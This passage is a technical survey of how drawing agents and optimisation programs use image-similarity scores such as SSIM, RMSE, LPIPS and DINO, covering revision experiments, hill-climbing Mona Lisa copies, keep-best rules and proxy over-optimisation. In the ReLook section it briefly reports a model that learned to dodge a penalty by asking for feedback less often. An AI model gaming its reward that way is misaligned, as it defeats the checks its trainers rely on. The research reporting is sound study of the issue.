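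The researchers compared a single attempt with three kinds of revision. The model could redraw the whole picture each time, write a snippet of code to add or replace one element, or choose an action and fill in the element's position, size and colour. They measured the compile rate, which is the share of files that produced a picture, and used DINO and LPIPS to measure likeness. The DINO score is an embedding similarity, so higher is closer. LPIPS is a distance between features from a deep network, so lower is closer. The last column below is a rough calculation that multiplies the DINO score by the compile rate, which counts every broken file as zero.

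| Method | Compile rate | DINO | LPIPS | DINO with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.630 | 0.704 | 0.396 | 0.44 |
| Redraw everything | 0.113 | 0.704 | 0.372 | 0.08 |
| Edit with code snippets | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.418 | 0.31 |
| Edit by filling in values | 0.650 | 0.633 | 0.413 | 0.41 |

Redrawing cut the share of files that compiled from 63% to 11%, and Perlman and colleagues calculated LPIPS and DINO scores only for those files. LPIPS improved from 0.396 to 0.372 and DINO did not change, but the remaining files may be the easy ones. For example, if a model copies five simple pictures with an LPIPS of 0.3 and five hard ones with 0.5, the average is 0.4. If revision then breaks all the hard files and leaves the simple ones untouched, the average improves to 0.3, although no picture has improved.

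Filling in values is the fairest method to compare with a single attempt, because about as many files compiled. It scored worse on both similarity measures, but it also builds the picture one element at a time, which may have caused the worse scores, rather than looking at the drawing.

Revision helped when software restricted the models to a small subset of SVG. Redrawing raised the DINO score from 0.411 for single attempts to 0.617. The compile rate fell from 0.830 to 0.647, but even with failures counted as zero, the score rose from about 0.34 to 0.40. The revised pictures were still less like the originals than unrestricted first attempts, so revision mostly recovered quality lost to the restriction.

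Revision can also look more helpful than it is when some first drafts fail to run. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports that two Qwen3-VL models raised their average scores by 1.5% and 0.4% when they revised charts drawn in code, but more of the code ran the second time. Among the charts that rendered both times, scores fell by 1.03% for the smaller model and 0.26% for the larger one.

Larger models can also draw worse when they see their own unfinished work. In *Render-in-the-Loop*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5 its part-drawn canvas as it copied illustrations in SVG. Its scores were worse than when it drew in one go: LPIPS, where lower is better, rose from 0.345 to 0.388, DINO fell from 0.894 to 0.883, and SSIM fell from 0.876 to 0.852. Both pixel and embedding measures worsened, so a quirk of SSIM is unlikely to explain the result. Liang and colleagues argue that models have not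 learned to connect a half-finished picture with the code that should come next. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on sequences of part-drawn canvases, its LPIPS on illustrations was 0.193, compared with 0.318 for the same model after ordinary training on SVG code.

### Where revision helped

In *VCode*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) got modest gains by splitting each revision into two steps. The model first writes down how its SVG drawing differs from the original image, including wrong colours, missing objects and misplaced shapes, and then edits the code to fix those differences. To grade the drawing, the researchers have GPT-4o-mini answer questions about the original image while looking only at the drawing. For example, if the original shows three sheep, GPT-4o-mini should be able to count three in the drawing.

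On a set of 218 questions, two revisions raised Claude 4 Opus's score from 37.5 to 39.5 and that of GLM-4.5V, an open-weight model, from 33.1 to 38.3. GPT-4o fell from 35.0 to 34.1 after one revision, then rose to 36.3 after the second. Claude 4 Opus improved far more, to 54.1, when Lin and colleagues gave it the output of tools that detect objects, trace their outlines and read text. Combining the tools with revision brought its score to 54.2.

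Some of the gain from the tools may come from captions rather than a closer likeness. The tools' instructions allowed the model to write the name of a famous person or painting beside its subject. Such a caption could help with questions that need background knowledge, where the score rose from 13.9 to 40.8.

In *IntroSVG*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report steadier progress from a single model trained both to draw from written prompts and to criticise the results. The model marks each drawing out of ten, suggests changes and revises it, up to three times, stopping early if the mark reaches 9.5. The loop does use a score, but that score is the model's own opinion. The researchers measured the results with FID, which compares the overall statistics of a batch of pictures with those of real examples; lower is better. FID improved in every round, from 29.76 to 28.69, 27.65 and 26.18. Two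 automatic ratings of visual appeal also rose.

The same loop worked for general models without special training. After three rounds, FID fell from 37.80 to 36.34 for GPT-4o, from 35.87 to 32.68 for GPT-5 and from 41.39 to 32.85 for Grok 4. Most of Grok 4's improvement may come from an unusually poor set of first drafts, since the model scored 33.07 with a single attempt in the paper's main comparison. FID also does not measure whether any particular drawing got better or matches its prompt.

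Specific outside feedback can help even an agent that can't see its drawing. In *DrawingBench* (Kim and Ryu, 2025), four models drew simple pictures using mouse movements and clicks, without ever seeing the canvas. A program checked each drawing against rules about tools, colours, size and position. If the score was below 0.9, the model received the score and a list of faults, then tried again. The average score rose from 0.925 to 0.954, and errors fell from 68 to 35. The feedback was detailed enough to act on. For example, a model that had forgotten the rectangle tool received the coordinates to click to select it.

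These gains show that the models could follow corrections, but not that the pictures looked better, because the same rules produced both the feedback and the final scores. One rule rewards a drawing for covering more of the canvas, so a model can raise its score by enlarging a circle that was already good. Kim and Ryu highlight a 32.8-point gain on complex scenes, but that category contains only one prompt. They also conclude that outside feedback is better than self-correction, although their experiment didn't test self-correction.

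*Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) reports that the appearance of web pages improved steadily when a separate visual critic reviewed each version, but only marginally when the model revised without a critique. But models can fail to use the feedback they get. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a Qwen model edited drawings written in TikZ, a drawing language for scientific papers. Most of its revisions left the quality unchanged, mainly because it failed to apply the feedback correctly.

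Several of these patterns show up in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* (Glaser, 2025), an informal test from November 2025. Models were asked to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, look at the result and keep improving it until they were satisfied. The models stopped after three to six versions. Claude Opus 4.1 added a chain connecting the pedals to the rear wheel, which made the bicycle more believable. GPT-5-Codex began with what Glaser calls a "layer cake of pelican parts" and added more layers. Most models kept their original composition and worked on details. Simon Willison, the programmer who devised the pelican task as a test of single attempts, recalls in a post of the same title that a similar trial of his own produced surprisingly little improvement (Willison, 2025).

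A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did better. In a follow-up to *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, Glaser called it the clear winner after it produced ten versions. By the model's own account, it added incorrect motion lines in the sixth version and didn't fix them until the tenth, so anyone who had stopped it at the eighth could have concluded that revision was making the picture worse. The test has no scores and only one run per model, so it illustrates what can happen but not how often.

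### What remains of the case against the score

Agents can waste revisions, and even damage good work, when no similarity score is involved. GPT-5.4's web pages peaked early and then declined, as rated by a judge that compared whole pictures, even though the model was given no pixel score. The same pattern in TryAI's test is therefore poor evidence that SSIM caused the decline.

None of these experiments ran the same agent with and without SSIM, so they can't rule out that the score makes a weak reviser worse. They do make that harder to prove, because one would have to show that drawings decline more when the agent can see the score than when it is hidden.

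They also suggest that a better similarity score may not be enough. Much of the successful feedback identified a particular fault, and a single DINOv2 score is no more specific than a single SSIM score. A computed comparison can be more informative than that. *RefineSVG* (2026), for example, trains a model to revise its drawing using a map of the differences between the drawing and the target.

A single number may be more useful for choosing between versions than for working out what to change. In *RECODE* (2025), an agent reproduces a chart in code and writes five revised versions in each round. A program keeps the one with the lowest mean squared error, and the agent continues from there. With each round, the copies came closer to the original charts and the agent answered questions about the charts more accurately, reaching 95% accuracy after two rounds. Charts are a favourable case for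 pixel error, because code can place their lines and bars almost exactly.

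## Programs that keep a change only when the score improves

Pixel error can also guide a copy of the Mona Lisa if the program discards every change that increases it. In December 2008 the programmer Roger Johansson tried to copy the painting with only 50 semi-transparent polygons, and described the project in Asynkron Systems' *Genetic Programming* (2008). Boing Boing's *Genetic Programming* (2008) reports 904,314 attempts and describes an image that "looks just like the Mona Lisa". The program contained no information about faces or paintings, and its only feedback was pixel error.

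### Johansson's polygons

The program stores its drawing as a list of instructions, each giving the colour, opacity and corners of one polygon. It starts from a random list and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the list and change the copy slightly at random.
2. Render the copy as an image.
3. Compare the image with the painting. For each pixel, the program squares the differences in red, green and blue, and adds them all to a running total.
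4. If the total is lower than before, replace the current list with the copy. Otherwise, discard the copy.

The total ranks drawings in the same order as an RMSE over the three colours. Only two drawings compete at any time, the current one and its altered copy, according to a follow-up from Asynkron Systems. Johansson was asked whether this was really hill climbing, a simple search that accepts steps up and refuses steps down. He defended the name "genetic programming" because his program mutates executable instructions, but the four steps are still a hill climb. The run took about three hours on his laptop, at roughly 84 attempts a second.

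Squared error works better here than in the eight-pixel example partly because polygons are broad. If a black patch is $w$ pixels wide and its copy is $d$ pixels to one side, with $d$ smaller than $w$, then $2d$ pixels are wrong, and each pixel the copy moves closer removes two errors. A ten-pixel patch that is three pixels off has six wrong pixels, compared with ten if it were left out. Moving a one-pixel line closer doesn't reduce the error until the line lands on the target.

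Small changes can also improve the score. The grey smear in the eight-pixel example has an RMSE of 0.25. If a program darkens the fourth pixel from 0.5 to 0.4 and lightens the fifth from 0.5 to 0.6, the RMSE falls to 0.20, and more steps of the same kind eventually produce the correct line. A program that draws with polygons can't adjust single pixels, but it can get a similar effect by slightly changing the polygons' position and opacity. An agent that draws whole pencil strokes would have to replace the smear with a line in exactly the right place, because a line one pixel off would raise the RMSE to 0.50.

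### One shape at a time

Michael Fogleman experimented with Johansson's idea for years before releasing his own version, *Primitive*, in September 2016. *Primitive* adds one shape at a time instead of adjusting them all together (Fogleman, 2016). It starts with a canvas filled with the average colour of the reference image, then tries random triangles, ellipses or other shapes and calculates the RMSE for each. It mutates a promising shape, for example by moving a corner or changing a radius, and keeps the mutation only if the RMSE improves. Once it has found a good shape, it fixes that shape in place and starts on the next.

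Hill climbing can get stuck on a shape that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. The program therefore repeats the search from several starting shapes. In *Primitive Pictures*, Fogleman reports that he also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse change to avoid getting stuck, but found hill climbing just as good and faster. He estimates that a picture becomes recognisable after about 50 to 200 shapes.

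Several shortcuts reduce the computation needed for each trial. The program shrinks large pictures to 256 pixels, rescores only the pixels that a shape covers, and calculates the best colour directly. For an opaque shape, the colour with the lowest squared error is the average of the reference pixels beneath it, which is also why the smear scored better than the misplaced line. Each shape therefore replaces the detail it covers with a flat colour. Viewers expect flat patches in a picture made of 100 triangles and may even like them, but they would be less forgiving of them in a pencil portrait.

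### Evolution strategies

Tian and Ha (2021), in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, showed that a better search method gets much closer to the Mona Lisa with the same number of shapes. Their method describes each transparent triangle with ten numbers: six for its corners, three for its colour and one for its opacity. A drawing of 50 triangles is a list of 500 numbers. At each step, the program makes a pool of slightly different lists, renders and scores them all, and uses the scores to estimate which direction would improve the drawing most. It then moves the list in that direction.

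After 10,000 steps, their copy reached a fitness of 99.62%, where fitness is 100% minus the pixel error. An older method based on mutation and simulated annealing reached 97.23% in the same number of steps, and still scored lower after 56 times as many. If the error is the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, the RMSEs are about 0.06 and 0.17. With the newer method, even ten triangles reached 98.02%, so the search method mattered more than the number of shapes.

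The program takes each step without first checking that it improves the score, so this method does not strictly keep only improvements. It avoids most bad steps by testing many variations before each step, so it scores many drawings for each of its 10,000 steps.

Tian and Ha also used the method to illustrate text. They replaced pixel error with the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the drawing and its embedding of a written prompt, such as "Self" or "A picture of Tokyo". With 50 triangles, the drawings settled within 2,000 steps, and four runs on the same prompt produced very different pictures. Adding triangles always brought copies closer to a reference image, but it sometimes made the pictures drawn from text worse. The Tokyo picture came out poorly with 200 triangles, and they suspected that so many overlapping triangles were hard to arrange. They judged these pictures by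 eye, so it is unclear whether the search failed to raise the CLIP score or raised it without improving the picture, as optimisers can do with CLIP. They had averaged the score over random crops of each drawing to make overfitting less likely.

### Returning the best version

Under a strict keep-best rule, the score of the current drawing can never fall. If $s_t$ is the score of the revision at step $t$, and higher is better, the score of the version in hand is

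$$b_t = \max(b_{t-1}, s_t)$$

A bad revision leaves $b_t$ unchanged, provided that the program has a copy of the best version to return to and the same drawing always gets the same score. Pixel error meets the second condition, but a language model acting as judge may not. The program can then keep a mediocre version that scored high by luck and reject better ones.

An invented run of six versions shows what difference the rule makes. The last column gives a held-out judge's marks out of ten.

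| Version | SSIM | Best SSIM so far | Person's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 4 |

An agent that hands in its last version gets 0.36, but it would get 0.44 by handing in its best-scoring version, without drawing anything differently. A program could also apply the rule during the run, as Johansson's does, rejecting version 4 and returning the agent to version 3 for another try. The later drawings would then differ from those in the table. Picking the best version at the end is easier, but the later revisions would still build on version 4, which scored lower than version 3.

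TryAI's tools had no undo command, so its models could not do either directly. The software running the loop could do both by saving a copy of the canvas each time the model looks at it.

### Nearly a million trials, or 27

Most random changes fail, so Johansson's approach needs a huge number of them. His program made 904,314 comparisons, about 33,000 times the 27 looks that IBM reports for Fable's Mona Lisa. In TryAI's test, each of Fable's looks cost about $1.47 and took about 48 seconds on average, including the drawing between looks. At that rate, 904,314 looks would cost about $1.3 million and take well over a year.

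A language model needs fewer trials than a random search, because it can see that a nose is too long and shorten it, while a random search has to find the right change by chance. But with only a few dozen trials, the agent can't rely on the score to correct poor judgement. If most of its revisions make the score worse, a keep-best rule will return an early version.

A string of rejections can still be useful, because it is a sign that it's time to stop. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains small language models. It reports that, on one test of science questions, the system made five attempts in a row to beat its peak accuracy of 72.6% and discarded them all. Fable's Mona Lisa would probably have produced a similar string of rejections, because its SSIM stayed flat for 22 looks.

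### Agents that reject bad revisions

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a keep-best rule into the training of models that write web pages. A second model scores each page from screenshots and suggests improvements. Even with good suggestions, the next version often scored lower, and an untrained model's pages got worse after two or three rounds. The researchers first penalised the page-writing model for any revision that lowered the score, but it learned to avoid the penalty by asking for feedback less often.

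They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far. After a rejection, the agent tries again, up to ten times per round. If all ten attempts fail, it stops revising and keeps the best version. On 300 web tasks, the average score rose from 25.84 without the rule to 27.88 with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these final scores, but a Qwen model did the scoring during training, so the agent had not simply learned to produce what Gemini scores highly.

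The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rejecting bad pages, since the rule also gave the agent up to ten tries at each revision. The rule operated during training too, so part of the gain may come from better training examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule might reduce exploration, because a page sometimes has to get worse before it improves.

*Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026) tested a similar safeguard in an agent that revises interactive web pages for three rounds. Carrying the best version into each new round raised the final score from 48.56 to 50.34. Nearly all of the gain was in how well the pages worked rather than how they looked, because the rule stopped later edits from overwriting buttons and menus that already worked. The rule might help less with a pencil drawing, which has no working parts for a later edit to break.

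In *VisionDirector* (2025), an agent edits pictures to satisfy prompts with between 10 and 23 goals, such as adding an object or changing the lighting, working on one or two at a time. After each edit, a model that can read images checks which goals the picture meets. If the edit made the match worse, the system restores the previous best picture and tries the remaining goals in a different order. The full system met a 0.78 share of the goals with a specially trained planner and 0.74 without one. Without rollback, the share was also 0.74. If that test used the trained planner, which seems likely, rollback raised the share by about four percentage points.

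| System | Without the safeguard | With it | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLook | 25.84 | 27.88 | Quality of web pages, out of 100 |
| Rendering-in-the-Loop | 48.56 | 50.34 | Function and appearance of web pages |
| VisionDirector | 0.74 | 0.78 (probable comparison) | Share of goals met |

These gains are modest but all in the same direction. Selection can also help without any revision. In another test from *VisionDirector*, an image generator met 66.8% of the goals with a single picture and 70.5% when a model picked the best of four. Step-by-step refinement reached 71.2%, only slightly more. However, 29.5% of the refined pictures met at least 80% of their goals, compared with 23.1% of those picked from four.

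*GameAtlas* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-6.1 Sol built a 3D model from an image, with no rule forcing it to keep its best work. After its fifth attempt scored 80.8, Sol restored the saved version, checked the exported file and submitted it. This is a single run, but it suggests that a recent model with access to its old files can keep a good version by itself.

Limiting the number of revisions is a simpler precaution. In *EditRefiner* (2026), most of the improvement in edited photographs came in the first one or two rounds. Running a fourth round didn't consistently give better results than using the system's automatic stopping rule, because errors built up.

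### More selection on a flawed score

A keep-best rule prevents only the declines that the score measures. In the invented run, the person likes version 5 best, but the rule discards it because its SSIM is 0.01 below that of version 3. The rule returns version 3, which is still better than returning version 6.

The rule can also make a bad change permanent. If an agent smudged the misplaced line in the eight-pixel example, the program would keep the smudge, then reject any redrawn line that was off by a pixel. Without the rule, the agent could restore the line by ignoring the score.

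More trials make such faults more important, because each one is another chance to find a change that raises the score without improving the picture. Random errors in the score have a similar effect. If a judge's marks have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two points, and an agent submits ten equally good drafts, the top mark will be about three points above the average. Marking the winner again would expose this kind of error, but it wouldn't expose the fact that SSIM scores a smear above a misplaced line, because SSIM gives the same result every time. Researchers have measured the resulting loss of quality in language models that pick the highest-scoring of many answers.

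A rule that kept the canvas with the highest SSIM would have returned Gemini's Mona Lisa as it was at about the fifth look. This would have preserved a good likeness if Gemini's later changes ruined it, but discarded a better picture if those changes improved the drawing in ways that SSIM missed.

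## Images optimised directly for RMSE, SSIM and their rivals

Image researchers have optimised pictures for similarity scores far more intensively than an agent does when it revises its drawing a few dozen times. Their programs calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat this many times. Faults in the resulting pictures come mostly from the score rather than from clumsy drawing. The main results date from 2008 to 2020. Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms most of them and corrects a few.

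### Pictures with equal scores

SSIM had already beaten squared error at predicting people's ratings of 779 damaged photographs when Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, argued that no such collection could settle the matter, because it covers almost none of the possible images. They had a computer construct the pictures on which two scores disagree most. For RMSE and SSIM, the method works like this:

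1. Add random noise to a photograph.
2. Calculate which change to the pixels would raise SSIM fastest, and remove the part of that change that would alter RMSE.
3. Move the pixels a small step in the remaining direction and correct any drift in RMSE.
4. Repeat until SSIM stops rising. Then return to the noisy photograph and push SSIM as low as it will go.
5. Swap the scores, holding SSIM fixed while pushing RMSE to its lowest and highest values.

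In symbols, if $g_1$ is the gradient of the fixed score and $g_2$ the gradient of the other, step 2 gives the direction

$$g = g_2 - \frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{g_1\cdot g_1}\,g_1$$

The result is two pairs of pictures. If viewers can easily tell which picture in a pair is better, the score that rates them equal has failed. If the two pictures look alike, that is only weak evidence for the score, because the search may have stopped before it found the worst case.

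In one example, the noisy photograph had an RMSE of about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that RMSE, the picture with the highest SSIM looks very good, while the one with the lowest has lost many important structures. The two pictures with equal SSIM both have obvious flaws. The one with the higher RMSE looks worse overall because its damage is concentrated in a few places and is extremely noticeable. SSIM probably doesn't reflect this because it is an average over windows. If an eye fills 1% of the windows in a portrait, completely ruining the eye lowers the score by only about 0.01.

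Five viewers, one of them an author of the paper, then compared 200 pairs made from ten photographs at ten noise levels. At the lowest noise levels, they did no better than chance at picking the better picture. At medium and high levels, they picked it far more reliably when the two pictures had equal RMSE than when they had equal SSIM, so RMSE was the worse score. When SSIM was equal and the noise was heavy, they often disagreed about which picture was better.

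The newer learned scores fail a similar test. In *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025) held the pixel error constant and optimised images for several perceptual scores, including DISTS. Pushing the existing scores towards a perfect match produced unnatural artefacts even at an RMSE of 0.06, while optimising their own measure produced none even at 0.32. Their measure adds noise to both images, has a neural network try to remove it, and compares the network's errors. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge that the measure takes too much computation to be a convenient optimisation target.

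### Eleven scores as training targets

In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested the use of scores to guide practical tasks. They first screened 17 scores by having a program start from noise or a compressed photograph and change the pixels to improve the picture's score against the original. With DISTS and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares the images at several sizes, the program recovered the original. With many of the others, the score improved substantially but the picture looked worse than the starting image.

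This is a very clear case of proxy over-optimisation. Ding and colleagues explain that the failing scores reduce each picture to a smaller set of features and compare only those. Very different pictures can share the same features, so a near-perfect score doesn't guarantee that two pictures look alike.

They kept 11 scores and used each to train neural networks for four tasks: removing noise, sharpening blurred photographs, enlarging small ones by a factor of four, and compressing images. They first trained every network on mean absolute error (MAE), the average absolute difference between matching pixels, and then on its assigned score. The 11 scores did not include RMSE or ordinary SSIM, so MAE and MS-SSIM are the closest substitutes. The table groups the scores by the faults they tended to produce.

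| Training target | What it mainly compares | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Pixel values | Blur |
| MS-SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern at several sizes | Blur |
| NLPD | Local contrast, modelled on early vision | Blur |
| CW-SSIM | Patterns, with tolerance for small shifts | Blur and repeating patterns |
| FSIM, GMSD, VSI | Strength of edges | Ripples beside edges |
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | Statistics of filtered images | White dots |
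| VIF | Information kept from the original | Exaggerated contrast |
| LPIPS, DISTS | Features from a deep network | Leftover noise that resembles texture |

CW-SSIM is particularly relevant to drawing because it was designed to fix SSIM's sensitivity to small shifts. When used as a training target, it still produced blurry enlargements and added a repeating pattern to compressed pictures. A score that tolerates misplaced lines is therefore not necessarily safe to optimise.

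For the human test, 25 people saw pairs of restored pictures beside the original and chose the better one. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs. The networks trained on MS-SSIM and MAE ranked highest for noise removal, while those trained on DISTS and LPIPS ranked highest in the other three tasks. DISTS and LPIPS differed by a statistically significant amount only for enlargement, where DISTS did better.

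MS-SSIM predicts people's ratings of damaged photographs much better than MAE does, yet as a training target it had no significant advantage in any of the four tasks. MAE, the simplest of the 11 scores, also beat many of the more elaborate ones. According to Ding and colleagues, results differed between tasks because scores that favour smooth pictures suit noise removal, whereas the other tasks require a network to replace lost detail.

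They also checked how often each score ranked the viewers' preferred picture higher. In the table, 50% is chance level, and PSNR replaces RMSE because it gives the same ranking.

| Score | Noise removal | Sharpening | Enlargement | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 62.7% | 51.8% | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| SSIM | 63.6% | 57.5% | 59.9% | 64.9% |
| MS-SSIM | 62.3% | 56.8% | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| LPIPS | 65.7% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 83.4% |
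| DISTS | 60.2% | 79.0% | 70.4% | 83.3% |

In the sharpening task, PSNR was almost useless for choosing between two results, and SSIM was only slightly better. A keep-best rule relies on such choices, so it would have worked much better with LPIPS or DISTS on these pictures. However, the restored photographs lined up with their originals, which a freehand copy rarely does.

### Why the safest guess is a blur

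Networks trained on pixel error produce blur because their input doesn't fully determine the correct output. Suppose a network must restore a thin black line in a damaged photograph, and the line is equally likely to have been in any of ten columns. The table gives the expected error in one row of pixels, summed over the ten columns, with black as 0 and white as 1.

| Guess | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
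|---|---|---|
| Crisp black line in one of the ten columns | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Blank paper | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faint grey band across all ten (value 0.9) | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The crisp line is wrong nine times out of ten, and each error affects two pixels. The faint band is always wrong, but only slightly, so it has the lowest squared error.

The same thing happens with any uncertain pixel. If its true value is $X$ and the network guesses $a$, then

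$$\mathbb{E}[(X-a)^2] = \text{Var}(X) + (\mathbb{E}[X]-a)^2$$

The network can't reduce the first term, and the second is zero when $a$ is the average of the possible values. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is therefore the average of all the possible pictures, weighted by their probability, and an average of sharp pictures is usually blurred.

MAE's best guess is instead the median, which in this example is blank paper, so the line is lost under either score. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, found a similar pattern when they added noise to a grid of handwritten digits and blank squares. Minimising squared error gave blurred digits. Choosing the most probable picture for each square avoided the blur but produced more blank squares as the noise increased.

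### The perception-distortion trade-off

A better score can reduce this problem, but Blau and Michaeli proved that no score removes it in general. In their setting, a program receives only a damaged version of an original image $X$, from which it can't recover $X$ exactly, and outputs $\hat{X}$. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between the two, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]$, where $\Delta$ can be squared error, $1 - \text{SSIM}$, a distance between deep features, or any other measure that is zero for a perfect copy.

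Perceptual quality, in their sense, is the difference $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$ between the distribution of real images and the distribution of the program's outputs, so lower is better. It does not measure likeness to the original. One common measure of this difference is the total-variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$. An ideal observer who tries to tell real images from restored ones is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}d_{\text{TV}}$, which equals chance when the distributions match.

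The best perceptual quality available at a distortion of no more than $D$ is

$$P(D) = \min \left\{\, d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D \,\right\}$$

where the minimum covers every way of producing $\hat{X}$ from the damaged image. The theorem states that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ increases, and that under a mild condition on $d$ its curve is convex. On the sloping part of the curve, a program can reduce distortion only by making its outputs easier to tell from real images. The curve is steepest at the low-distortion end, where a small gain in accuracy costs the most realism.

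Blau and Michaeli also showed that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, which means an increase of at most 41% in RMSE. The missing-line example reaches this limit. A crisp line in a random one of the ten columns always looks like a real line, and its expected squared error is 1.8, twice the 0.9 of the faint band.

They then compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs, using six measures of distortion and an automatic score for realism. No program had both the lowest distortion and the best realism, and among the leading programs, those with lower distortion scored worse for realism. Programs further from the limit could improve both at once. The trade-off was milder for distortion measures that better capture the content of a picture.

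The trade-off is now a standard part of compression research. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) cites it as a strong argument against the hope that better distortion scores will eventually remove all artefacts. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers an extension that adds compressed file size as a third quantity.

### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Despite the success of LPIPS and DISTS, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, found no consistent link between how well a score predicts human ratings and how well it works as a training target. They built six versions of DISTS, each with features from a different network, and used them to train a program that enlarges photographs. They then graded the results with four automatic quality scores. The table shows the average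 of the four scores for some of the targets, compared with 64.4 for the original photographs.

| Training target | Average quality |
|---|---|
| DISTS with VGG-16 features | 59.4 |
| DISTS with an untrained VGG-16 | 58.0 |
| DISTS with ResNet-50 features | 54.4 |
| MAE only | 52.0 |
| DISTS with CLIP features | 42.0 |

VGG-16 is an older image-recognition network. The untrained version, which has random weights, was the worst of the six at predicting human ratings but a better target than ResNet-50 or CLIP. The CLIP version did worse than plain pixel error, although adding a small amount of pixel error raised its result to 52.9. When Zhang and colleagues added a second network that learned to distinguish enlarged photographs from real ones, the five trained versions scored within half a point of each other.

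These grades come from automatic scores, which can be wrong in their own ways, and the experiment covers only one task and one program. It didn't test the cosine similarity of whole-image embeddings, and its six targets didn't include DINOv2. Still, it shows that how well a score has rated images is a poor guide to how well it will work as an optimisation target.

A large human study, *Drop-In Perceptual Optimization for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Özyılkan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is closer to drawing. It uses a method that builds a scene from up to several million soft coloured blobs, or splats, much as a painter builds a picture from dabs of paint. A program adjusts the splats until they match photographs of the scene. The usual target combines MAE with SSIM and tends to give blurry textures. The researchers replaced it with a score that compares the average and spread of deep features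 within small regions, so one patch of grass can match another without having every blade in the same place.

In the study, 428 people made 39,320 comparisons, choosing which of two pictures looked closer to the real view. They preferred pictures optimised for the new score combined with a little of the old one over pictures optimised for the old score alone, by 2.3 to 1. Without the old score, and with too few splats, the program sometimes stretched a few of them into a web of thin lines that had roughly the right texture statistics but looked wrong. Including a small amount of pixel error in the score suppressed the webs. In one scene of Barcelona, people preferred the new score's pictures to the old score's by 2.4 to 1, and the combination's to the old score's by 3.2 to 1.

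*OPERA* (2026), which describes an agent for restoring damaged images, also combines several scores for this reason. When the researchers trained the agent's planning stage on only two scores, neither of which compares the result with the original, both scores improved but the restored images became slightly less like the originals.

### The case for pixel error and SSIM

Pixel scores are quick to compute, which let Johansson's program run nearly a million trials on a laptop in 2008. Özyılkan and colleagues found that their texture score made training about 4.5 times slower, or 2.8 times after some tuning. Speed is essential for a random search like Johansson's, but it hardly matters for an agent that makes a few dozen revisions.

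Pixel and structural scores are also easy to inspect. A map of the difference at each pixel shows where a copy is wrong, and an agent could use it to decide what to correct. A distance between deep features is harder to trace to a particular mistake. Ding and colleagues list this difficulty and the computation required as drawbacks of LPIPS and DISTS, and say that MAE and MS-SSIM are still valuable because they are simple and robust.

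Sensitivity to position and colour can also be a strength. DISTS deliberately tolerates modest changes in shape, but in a portrait a slightly narrower face may no longer look like the same person. RMSE calculated over red, green and blue would detect a blue dress painted green, which a greyscale SSIM could miss. *ChatVis* (2025), a paper on an agent that makes scientific visualisations, treats this sensitivity as a weakness, because people may still consider images that differ in position or colour very similar.

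SSIM-type scores can be reliable when the copy is already good. *From Global to Granular* (2026) started with slightly damaged pictures and raised one score while preventing a rival from improving. Gains in MS-SSIM consistently made the pictures look better, even when DISTS was the rival. The failures at high noise levels are consistent with this result, because a slightly damaged picture leaves much less room for a misleading improvement.

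### What applies to a drawing agent

Blur is the fault most likely to carry over to an agent's drawing, because a smudge tool can produce it with one command. Producing ripples and white dots requires control over individual pixels, which an agent with simulated pencils doesn't have. The agent also has no gradient showing which change would raise the score fastest.

Blau and Michaeli's theorem doesn't apply directly to an agent that can look at the reference image, because the theorem assumes that the program can't recover the original. A perfect copy would have both zero distortion and perfect realism. Their definition of perceptual quality also doesn't measure how closely an image matches the original. A program that ignored the Mona Lisa and produced random genuine Renaissance portraits would get a perfect realism score when judged against such portraits.

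The averaging argument still applies here, because the agent may know where a line belongs but not where its stroke will land. If the stroke is equally likely to land in any of ten columns, including the right one, the expected error is again 1.8 for drawing the line, 1.0 for leaving it out and 0.9 for drawing a faint band. Unlike a restoration network, the agent can look at the result and try again. With an undo command, it would need ten attempts on average to place one line exactly, which is too many to finish a whole portrait in a few dozen revisions.

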